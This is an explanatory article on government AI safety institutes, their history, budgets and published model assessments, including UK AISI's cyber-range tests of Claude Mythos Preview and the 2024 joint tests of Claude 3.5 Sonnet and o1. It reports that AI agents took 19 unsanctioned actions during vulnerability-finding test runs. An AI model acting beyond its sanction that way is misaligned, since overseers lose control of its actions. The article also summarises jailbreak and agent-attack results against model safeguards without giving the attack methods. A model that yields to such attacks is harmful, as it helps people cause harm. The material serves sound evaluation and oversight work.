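# AI safety institutes and their public assessments of AI models

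## What are AI safety institutes, and what do they publish?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and India has announced an institute outside it. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. Most are not regulators. The British and American institutes cannot order a company to hand over a model or keep one off the market, so their testing before release depends on the access developers agree to give.

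Britain's AI Security Institute, which took that name in 2025, lists typical research subjects on its website. Its researchers study how much AI systems can help with cyber-attacks, how well current safety features prevent misuse, and whether models behave as their makers intend. They also study whether a model could do AI research on its own, copy itself or manipulate people, and how humans could keep control of a somewhat misaligned model, meaning one whose aims turned out to differ from its developers'.

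### The vocabulary of testing

Institutes work mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Models leave this category as newer ones surpass them, and they are often cheap to use by the following year.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. For example, a developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a classifier (a second, smaller program) that screens questions and answers for dangerous content. Testing abilities and testing safeguards can require quite different setups. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help somebody build a weapon will prefer a version with the safeguards switched off, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed.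 To learn whether an ordinary user could get the same help, the evaluator has to attack the safeguards as they stand.

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. If a model fails a task after one plain request, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have tried hard enough. Two teams can therefore test the same model on the same tasks and report different scores without either making a mistake.

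Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it to the public. It is the only kind of testing that can inform the decision to release, and it requires the developer's cooperation. After release, anyone with an account can test the model. If the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes its parameters, anyone with enough computing power can also run it themselves without asking permission. At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that reports its own evaluations of the model.

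Many of the newer tests concern AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents are harder to evaluate than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, explained why in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026), using the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the right booking existed at the end. An agent can pass that check despite making a huge mistake along the way, which an evaluator will find only by reviewing the whole series of steps. Kapoor added that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even in cases this simple.

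### How the institutes came about

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government set up in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework" and that outsiders had to test their models. In November 2023 he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, still under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The US government announced its own institute at the same time, shortly after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Japan followed in February 2024.

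The institutes had trouble getting access to models at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that many AI companies had not given them their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules and procedures. That may not have been the whole reason, but it gave governments a practical motive to cooperate, because a developer facing different demands from several institutes has grounds to delay giving access to any of them. The same month, the UK and the US agreed to conduct at least one joint safety test.

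At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, a wider group of governments agreed to link their institutes and released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members included Kenya, which had not taken part in the Seoul agreement, but not Germany or Italy, which had.

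The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The members plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems with the scientific community. They also plan to work towards common best practices for testing, which might include joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations. The guidance priority is to look for shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret tests. Inclusion means sharing information and tools with countries at all levels of development. The statement qualifies all four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and it describes only what the members plan or intend to do. It does not require any institute to test a particular model, share a result or publish anything.

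### Four changes of name

Several of these institutes soon dropped the word "safety" from their names. The UK was first, in February 2025, when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Ministers said the change reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Observers took it as a signal that the institute would not work on algorithmic bias or freedom of speech. Its work is still somewhat broader than the new name suggests, and includes research on how AI influences people's views and on society's ability to absorb the technology.

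The break was sharper in the United States, where Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the Commerce Department told the centre to help industry write voluntary standards, reach voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It also wanted the centre to look for backdoors and other hidden weaknesses in foreign systems. Model testing therefore remained part of the centre's work, with the emphasis now on security and competition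 with other countries.

The second American renaming came in October 2026, and it has less to do with the centre itself. In September President Donald Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The order's stated reason, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) recounted, was that the new term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently as a consequence of that order. The term invites confusion, because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. In CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an article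 from the same month, the centre was still a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. Its public assessments of 2025 and 2026 carry the older name, CAISI, which remains the more convenient one. (Canada's institute happens to use the same abbreviation.)

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large annual conference on AI research, the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained that the group's priorities had evolved, and that the science of measuring and evaluating AI had to keep pace with the technology. The UK became Network Coordinator at the same time, and in that role it helps to shape the members' approach to measurement. Some countries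 still use the word "safety" in their institutes' names. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, about a week before the San Diego meeting, and Canada and Japan have also kept the word.

### The ten members

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership alone is weak evidence that a country can test a frontier model. France and Australia joined before they had a dedicated body, as France created its institute in January 2025 and Australia announced one that November. Kenya joined without having given any details of an institute of its own. The mission statement therefore covers "government mandated offices" as well as institutes.

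The members also organise their work differently. The Canadian AI Safety Institute pays Canadian and foreign academics to do research through CIFAR, a research organisation, and also runs government-directed projects, including joint tests with other countries. UK AISI has a large technical staff and does most of its testing in-house. The comparison below covers five of the ten members.

| Institute | Host | Budget | Staff | Own model tests | Legal powers |
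|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | Yes, before and after release | None |
| CAISI (US) | Department of Commerce (NIST) | $10 million a year | "Tiny", in the words of Associated Press | Yes, but no longer publishes them | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | Draws on the National Research Council and CIFAR | Joint tests with other institutes | None |
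| Japan AISI | Information Technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | – | About 23 (2024) | Joint tests with other institutes | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Within the Commission's budget | Recruiting heavily since July 2026 | Has the right to evaluate models | Yes, under the AI Act |

The EU AI Office, in the last row, can demand information from developers and impose fines, while the other bodies in the table rely on developers' consent.

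The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes itself on its website as a research organisation within the government's science department. It also calls itself a "directorate", which in Whitehall means a division of a ministry. Its staff describe it as a startup in government, which in practice has meant hiring from AI companies and universities. One of its two research directors came from Google DeepMind, and the other leads a laboratory at Oxford.

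The American centre has a budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of the British one according to Associated Press, which is roughly consistent with the £66 million a year that UK AISI reports. The British budget is unusually large among the members. Canada's institute receives C$10 million a year, Singapore's receives S$10 million a year, and Australia has A$29.9 million to spend over four years. After conversion, each of these is less per year than the American budget. The American budget still looks small given the number of frontier developers in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models the centre would have to cover.

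The gap is likely to widen. In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, although HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period this funding covers. UK AISI also has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. This is a considerable advantage because long tests of agents need a lot of computing power, and a small budget limits how thoroughly an evaluator can elicit a model's abilities.

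### Kinds of publication

The best-known product of an institute is the model assessment, a report on how one or a few models performed in its tests. For example, UK AISI compared open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model after downloading it, so governments can use the lag to estimate how long a new cyber capability stays behind a company's controls. The figure applies only to cyber tasks, and the lag may be different in biology or persuasion. CAISI also published assessments until administration officials told it to stop in June 2026, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit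 as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

Several institutes work together on joint test reports, which cover the testing method as much as the models. In July 2025, members of the Network ran an exercise on the difficulties of evaluating agents, focusing on cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

A trend report pools results from many models to show how capabilities change over time. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the main example. A minister can learn more from such a report than from any single assessment, because one model's score means little to a non-specialist without earlier scores for comparison.

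Institutes also write technical primers, which explain one subject to readers who do not run tests themselves. One example is UK AISI's account of how AI models persuade people, which explains large experiments with conversational AI. The institute's researchers published the results of those experiments at the same time in the journal *Science*.

AI safety institutes also publish guidance on methods for other evaluators. In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a set of reporting practices intended to help people understand evaluation results and use them responsibly. Smaller institutes can contribute a good deal here, since advice on reporting does not require early access to models. UK AISI has also released its testing tool, Inspect, as open source so that outside researchers can run evaluations in the same way and build on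 them.

Incident reports are a newer kind of publication that describes something that went wrong, sometimes during the testing itself. On 4 August 2026, UK AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 test runs that required them to find software vulnerabilities. Seventeen of the 19 involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. These figures show that such behaviour occurs under test conditions, but they do not by themselves show that Mythos 5 is more prone to it than other models, because each model's count depends on how many of the 122 runs used it.

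One recent document fits none of these types. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK AISI wrote a four-page letter about the pace of AI development to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and it became public the next day at his request. In passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. It also believed, while "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The letter offers expert judgement about where the technology is going, which readers should hold to a different standard from a test score.

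## What does a public assessment of an AI model contain?

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, is a good example of a current model assessment. It examines how well the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, can carry out cyber-attacks on its own. UK AISI's follow-up in May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, added results for a newer version of the model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both are blog posts of a few pages, but they contain most of what a reader needs to interpret a score: which model the evaluators tested, what tasks they set, how much computing they allowed, how they counted success, and which conclusions they thought the results could not support.

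### The question and the model version

UK AISI tested how capable Mythos Preview was of attacking a network when someone directed it to and gave it access. The evaluation did not cover whether the model would attack without instructions, whether its safeguards would stop a criminal from using it, or whether Anthropic should release it.

A single model name can refer to several versions. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and evaluators may receive a different checkpoint from the one customers eventually use. UK AISI's April results for Mythos Preview came from pre-deployment testing. The institute then received a newer checkpoint, also called Mythos Preview, which scored higher, so "the Mythos Preview result" may refer to either set of figures. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change the institute's estimate of the frontier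 without any new release.

UK AISI reported little about the terms of its access. Neither post says how long the testing lasted or whether Anthropic had switched off any safeguards.

### Short challenges and long attacks

The simpler tasks in the evaluation were capture-the-flag challenges, a format that comes from hacking competitions. The evaluators hide a string of text, the "flag", in a computer system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness in the system to retrieve it. Scoring is easy to automate because it only requires checking whether the model produced the right string. UK AISI grades its challenges by the human skill they require, from "technical non-expert" through "apprentice" and "practitioner" to "expert". Some expert tasks require ten years of experience, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among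 strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the suite had 95 challenges when the institute tested GPT-5.5. They covered skills such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code.

A capture-the-flag challenge tests a few skills in isolation. A real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across several machines, and a model that is good at each step may still lose track of the overall attack. UK AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where it can measure a model's ability to carry out an entire attack.

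UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network. It has about 20 hosts (the machines on the network) spread over four subnets, or separate sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent starts inside the network without login credentials. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, use them to move from one machine to the next, and reach a protected database. UK AISI divided this attack into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

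Its other range, "Cooling Tower", concerns operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* described it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It has fewer steps than the first range but is not easier, as the results below show.

### Token budgets and scoring

The main limit on each attempt in these tests was the token budget, the maximum number of tokens the model could process. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. An agent that ran out of tokens had to stop, even if it was making progress.

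UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, 50 million on the practitioner and expert challenges, and 2.5 million on the two easier levels. These limits strongly affect the results. Across its suite of short cyber tasks, UK AISI found that models solved around 8% of tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. On the ranges, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The range results therefore probably underestimate what the model could do in the same network.

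UK AISI sometimes limits a model deliberately. In May it capped all its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens to estimate the pace of progress, because without a cap the newest models succeed too often for the calculation to work. The cap keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 failed at least one attempt at a long task under the cap, then solved it on every attempt once the institute removed the cap.

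UK AISI reported how many attempts on the ranges finished the whole attack and how many steps the model completed on average. The average also counts progress in failed attempts, which helps when complete attacks are rare. UK AISI ran older models on the same range for comparison, but not always under the same conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts at the full budget, like Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.5 had only five, and GPT-4o never had more than 10 million tokens. A chart comparing all these models is good evidence of a broad trend but weaker evidence of the gap between any old model and a new one.

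### The results

Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges in April. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025, according to UK AISI.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps Mythos Preview completed, which leaves an average of about 18 for its seven failed attempts. That is only slightly above Opus 4.6's overall average, so most of the gap between the two models came from the three complete attacks.

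A failed test needs an explanation as well as a score. For example, Mythos Preview did not finish the Cooling Tower cyber range in April, but UK AISI warned against concluding that the model is weak at attacking industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the attempt didn't really test that ability.

In May the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete both. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The Decoder and Digital Watch had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. In its follow-up, UK AISI did not explain the change.

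Mythos Preview's score on expert challenges also changed. It was 73% in April, but Digital Watch later reported 68.6%, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.5. A different selection of tasks or a new set of attempts could explain the drop, which is large enough to put Mythos Preview behind GPT-5.5 instead of ahead of it.

UK AISI concluded from its April results that Mythos Preview can autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended enterprise systems once somebody has gained access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. In May it cautioned that it had timed human experts on a little over a third of the short tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and that only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

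### What ten attempts can establish

Neither post gives a margin of error for the numbers of completed attacks, but readers can calculate one. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts may have a true success rate (the share it would achieve over a very large number of attempts) above or below 30%. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time.

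ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute's guidance on reporting, recommends such intervals for almost all evaluations. (ISED is the ministry that hosts the institute.) It gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and puts the 95% interval at 74% to 89%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, reproduces these figures. If p is the observed share of successes and n the number of attempts, the two ends of the interval are

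(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The idea behind the formula is fairly simple. If the true rate were q, the observed share would vary around q with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). The interval contains every value of q that lies within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the observed share. Squaring that condition gives a quadratic equation in q, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval.

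For 83 out of 100, p is 0.83 and z²/n is 0.0384. The centre of the interval is (0.83 + 0.0192) ÷ 1.0384, or 0.818, and the part after the ± sign is 0.073. The interval runs from 0.745 to 0.891, which rounds to ISED's 74% to 89%.

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, z²/n is ten times larger, at 0.384. The centre moves to (0.3 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384, or 0.356, and the margin grows to 0.248, so the interval is 11% to 60%. The table shows the same calculation for the other results.

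| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian example, 83 of 100 | 83% | 74% to 89% |
| Mythos Preview in April, The Last Ones, 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Newer checkpoint in May, The Last Ones, 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Newer checkpoint in May, Cooling Tower, 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 in May, The Last Ones, 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Any model that fails all ten attempts | 0% | 0% to 28% |

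The last row shows why the Wilson formula suits small samples. For a model that fails all ten attempts, a simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the model can never succeed.

A small sample can show that a model is able to do something. One genuine success on The Last Ones proves that Mythos Preview can finish it under those conditions, and three make it very unlikely that the first was a fluke. If the true success rate were only 1%, the chance of three or more successes in ten attempts would be about one in 9,000. Ten attempts may be enough for a government that wants to know whether a certain kind of attack has become possible.

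They are much less useful for showing that one model is better than another. The newer checkpoint succeeded twice as often as the April version or GPT-5.5, but the intervals overlap heavily. Overlap is only a rough guide, so a direct test of the difference is better. If both models had the same true success rate, chance alone would divide nine successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 42 attempts per model. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that could require more than four billion tokens for every model on the chart.

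Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounted how Anthropic had treated Mythos Preview as a major jump in cyber capability, while sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 was on par with it on several cyber benchmarks. The results on The Last Ones cannot settle which of the two models is stronger. Even Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, which never finished the range, is not conclusive if only complete attacks are counted, because three successes against none in ten attempts each could be due to chance. The averages of 22 steps for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6 are better evidence because they draw on all 20 attempts, although UK AISI's chart shows only the lowest and highest runs around each average.

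The Wilson calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. More importantly, all ten attempts were on a single network, so the interval gives some idea of what would happen if UK AISI ran The Last Ones again, but not of what would happen on a different network of similar difficulty. By contrast, the 100 questions in the Canadian example stand for a wider class of similar questions, which allows the kind of generalisation most readers want to make.

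### The first published assessments, in 2024

On 19 November 2024, the British institute and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI) shared results of parallel pre-deployment testing for the first time, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had been on the market since 22 October, so the public saw the results about four weeks after its release. Anthropic had seen the initial findings beforehand.

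The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The two institutes ran separate tests in each domain and helped each other with methods and interpretation. A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, but without a safeguards section. The version they tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release.

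For the cyber tests, both institutes used capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI took 40 from Cybench, a public benchmark. UK AISI chose 47, most of them private so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. The institutes compared Sonnet with its predecessor, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. The o1 report added the upgraded Sonnet as a comparison model.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
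|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks, technical non-expert level (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks, apprentice level (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (CAISI) | 57% | 46% or 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

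Two cells have two values because the summaries and detailed results differ. In the o1 report, for example, o1's score on apprentice-level tasks is 46% in the summary and 36% in the body. This discrepancy, which looks like a small editing error, determines whether o1 matched Sonnet or fell behind it.

The cyber scores in the table are "Pass@10" rates, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. This measure suits cases where the user can easily check the result and try again. It can be much higher than a single-attempt rate. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in ten about 97% of the time. At 11%, the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview in April, the figure would be about 69%. Both Mythos Preview checkpoints would have counted as passing The Last Ones by this measure. An intruder in a real network might not get ten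 tries, because a failed one could alert the defenders.

On Cybench, o1 did better than the earlier models. It scored ten percentage points higher than the upgraded Sonnet, but this difference is smaller than its standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. The institutes also published a result for every task, and o1 solved every task the upgraded Sonnet solved plus four more. If the two models were equally good, all four of those tasks would favour the same model only one time in eight. This is still not strong evidence that o1 is better, but it is a good deal stronger than the totals alone. The Mythos Preview posts contain no task-by-task results.

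The same Sonnet model also scored differently in the two reports. Its Cybench score rose from 32.5% to 35%, a difference of one task. Its score on the machine-learning tasks fell from 57% to at most 49% after CAISI changed the number of attempts and the rules for ending them. Scores from different reports are therefore hard to compare even when the test has the same name.

In biology, CAISI used multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark that includes human expert scores for comparison. Both models did worse than the experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols and interpreting scientific figures, and about as well at reading tables. With software tools, Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. For o1, CAISI rewrote some of these questions so that the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one, and scores generally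 fell. Some of the errors were tiny, such as answering 380 when the correct length was 379. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model.

The clearest findings concerned Sonnet's safeguards. UK AISI had developed a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) against the previous version of Sonnet, and it used the same jailbreak on the new one. The new version complied with 77.8% of the harmful requests from a public set on a single try, and with 97.8% at least once in five tries. A simple attack template for agents raised compliance with harmful agent tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. These effects are so large that statistical uncertainty hardly matters. An automated grader scored the answers, and UK AISI staff checked samples of its work by hand. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that the safeguards would not reliably stop determined actors, which was consistent with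 earlier research on other public models.

In long disclaimers in both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. They described the findings as preliminary and partial, and said that their comparisons could not reliably rank models. One reason for this caution was that the evaluators had adapted their agent software to the two Sonnet models, which made them less likely to miss a dangerous improvement in the new version but could put the other models at a disadvantage. Another was that the early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but acknowledged that a version better suited to tool use might have scored higher.

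### What has changed in form

The 2024 report on Sonnet was a technical document of more than 40 pages, accompanied by a short public summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The report described the agent's tools, its step limits and the scoring rules for each test. The Mythos Preview assessment is closer in length to the summary. It comes from one institute and covers one domain, while the Sonnet report covered four. A non-specialist can read it in a few minutes, but it gives outside researchers much less material for checking the results.

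The tasks have become longer and harder. In 2024 most of UK AISI's cyber challenges were at the two lowest levels of difficulty. Staff also tried helping Sonnet by hand, and on one apprentice-level task they guided it until it had a correct plan, but it still could not carry the plan out. By 2026 the hardest test was a complete attack on a network with no human help.

Budgets have grown along with the tasks. On Cybench, each attempt ended after 100 messages. CAISI found that cutting this to 50 lowered Sonnet's success rate by less than one percentage point, so a larger budget would probably have made little difference to that model. But Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so the budget an evaluator sets now affects the published score much more directly.

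The reporting of uncertainty has changed less consistently. Both 2024 reports put error bars of one standard error around average scores. These bars are narrower than 95% intervals and capture the true value only about two-thirds of the time. The May 2026 follow-up gives 95% intervals for its estimates of how long a task each model can complete, but not for the results on the cyber ranges.

UK AISI also draws firmer conclusions than it used to. In 2024 the institutes would not vouch for their own comparisons between models, but in April 2026 UK AISI called Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models" and named the next best model on its range. The post ends with advice for organisations, such as installing security updates regularly, controlling access to systems and keeping comprehensive logs, which would be sensible whether the true success rate on The Last Ones were 11% or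 60%.

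## What do the institutes disclose, and what do they withhold?

The Network's members agree that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to replicate a result. By February 2026 they had not agreed how far this should apply to tests of dangerous abilities, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what to share among the open questions. The Canadian institute took up the matter in its July post for the Network. ISED argued there for openness as the default, with evaluators holding back only what they have a specific reason to hold back. The post covers more kinds of testing than the Network's joint guidance on methods, since NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) leaves out safeguard tests, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. (NAAIMES is an abbreviation of the Network's new name.)

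### What a reader needs to know

ISED asks evaluators to report the intent of the test, its method, the model's specifications, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

Unless an institute discloses what a test was meant to measure, readers cannot tell what the score means. An ordinary customer might ask a model something harmful once, while a criminal can rephrase the request hundreds of times. If each rephrasing had an independent 2% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 87%. A reported failure rate of 2% could therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on which user the evaluators had in mind.

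Readers can tell from the method whether a score measures what its name suggests. Many evaluators use a second language model to grade answers, and ISED wants them to disclose that model's version, its instructions and how often people checked its work. If the grader mistakes vague answers for refusals, the safeguards will look stronger than they are. A larger test would not correct this, because the errors all go in the same direction. Evaluators should also describe the language and date of their questions. The correct answer to "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" changes over time, so a model may get it wrong only because its training data is old.

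Missing specifications make it hard to connect a score with a product. In May 2024 UK AISI published results for models that it identified only by colours such as Red and Purple, according to Longterm Wiki. Readers could compare the models but could not tell which one they were using. Scores also depend on the test settings. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI noted that its own scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributed to differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets.

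A report also needs confidence intervals and a warning if a test has become so easy that it no longer separates the models. On the three mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's evaluation, all four models scored between 90% and 100%. DeepSeek V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three, but a lead of one to five points so close to the maximum score is weak evidence that it is better at mathematics.

Finally, readers need to know an evaluator's interests to judge which way it might be biased. ISED is mainly concerned with ties to developers, which matter for institutes too because most of them need developers' goodwill to get early access. Governments also have their own interests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre's official page, lists among its tasks evaluating US and "adversary" systems and ensuring US dominance of international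 standards. This is a good reason to want independent checks of the centre's findings about Chinese models, though it does not make those findings wrong.

### Reasons to withhold

ISED accepts three reasons for keeping part of an evaluation from the public, one of which is dangerous content. To test whether a model can help somebody make a weapon, evaluators may need detailed questions with correct answers, and the answer key is itself dangerous. ISED would share such material only with vetted recipients who need it. Everyone else should learn how the evaluators built and validated the test, and should get metadata (such as the test set's size and subject) and perhaps some synthetic examples (invented questions that resemble the real ones but are safe to publish). Policymakers rarely need more than this. For example, UK AISI's trends report finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts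 at troubleshooting laboratory work in chemistry and biology, and a reader can understand this finding without seeing the questions.

Evaluators may also withhold attack techniques. People could repeat a successful jailbreak from a complete account of it, and a skilled reader may be able to work out the rest from a partial one. The case for withholding them is strongest for closed models, where the developer can fix the weakness before many people learn of it. It is weaker for open-weight models, whose users can bypass the safeguards anyway, as NIST (2026) noted of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Withholding a technique may still be worthwhile if it also works on closed models.

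The third reason is contamination. Developers train models on text from the internet, so published test questions can end up in the training data. A model may then do well because it has seen the questions, and its score no longer predicts how it will handle new ones. Some evaluators put a distinctive marker, called a "canary string", in their published test files so that others can detect contamination or filter the files out. ISED considers this insufficient because public material is hard to keep out of training data. It recommends withholding part of every test set and comparing a model's scores on the published and withheld parts.

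Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 published questions correctly but only 70 of 100 similar questions that the institute has kept private. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 5.5 percentage points. The 20-point gap is more than three times as large, which strongly suggests contamination. If the institute had kept only ten questions private and the model answered seven correctly, the standard error would be about 15 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence. Another argument for withholding a large share is that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, which could raise a model's score even on questions it has never seen. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold, according to ISED.

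CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 shows how much the choice of tests can matter. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI described two of its nine benchmarks as held out and uncontaminated: PortBench, its own software engineering test, and a private set of abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.6 led DeepSeek V4 by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but by only five on SWE-Bench Verified and one on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions.

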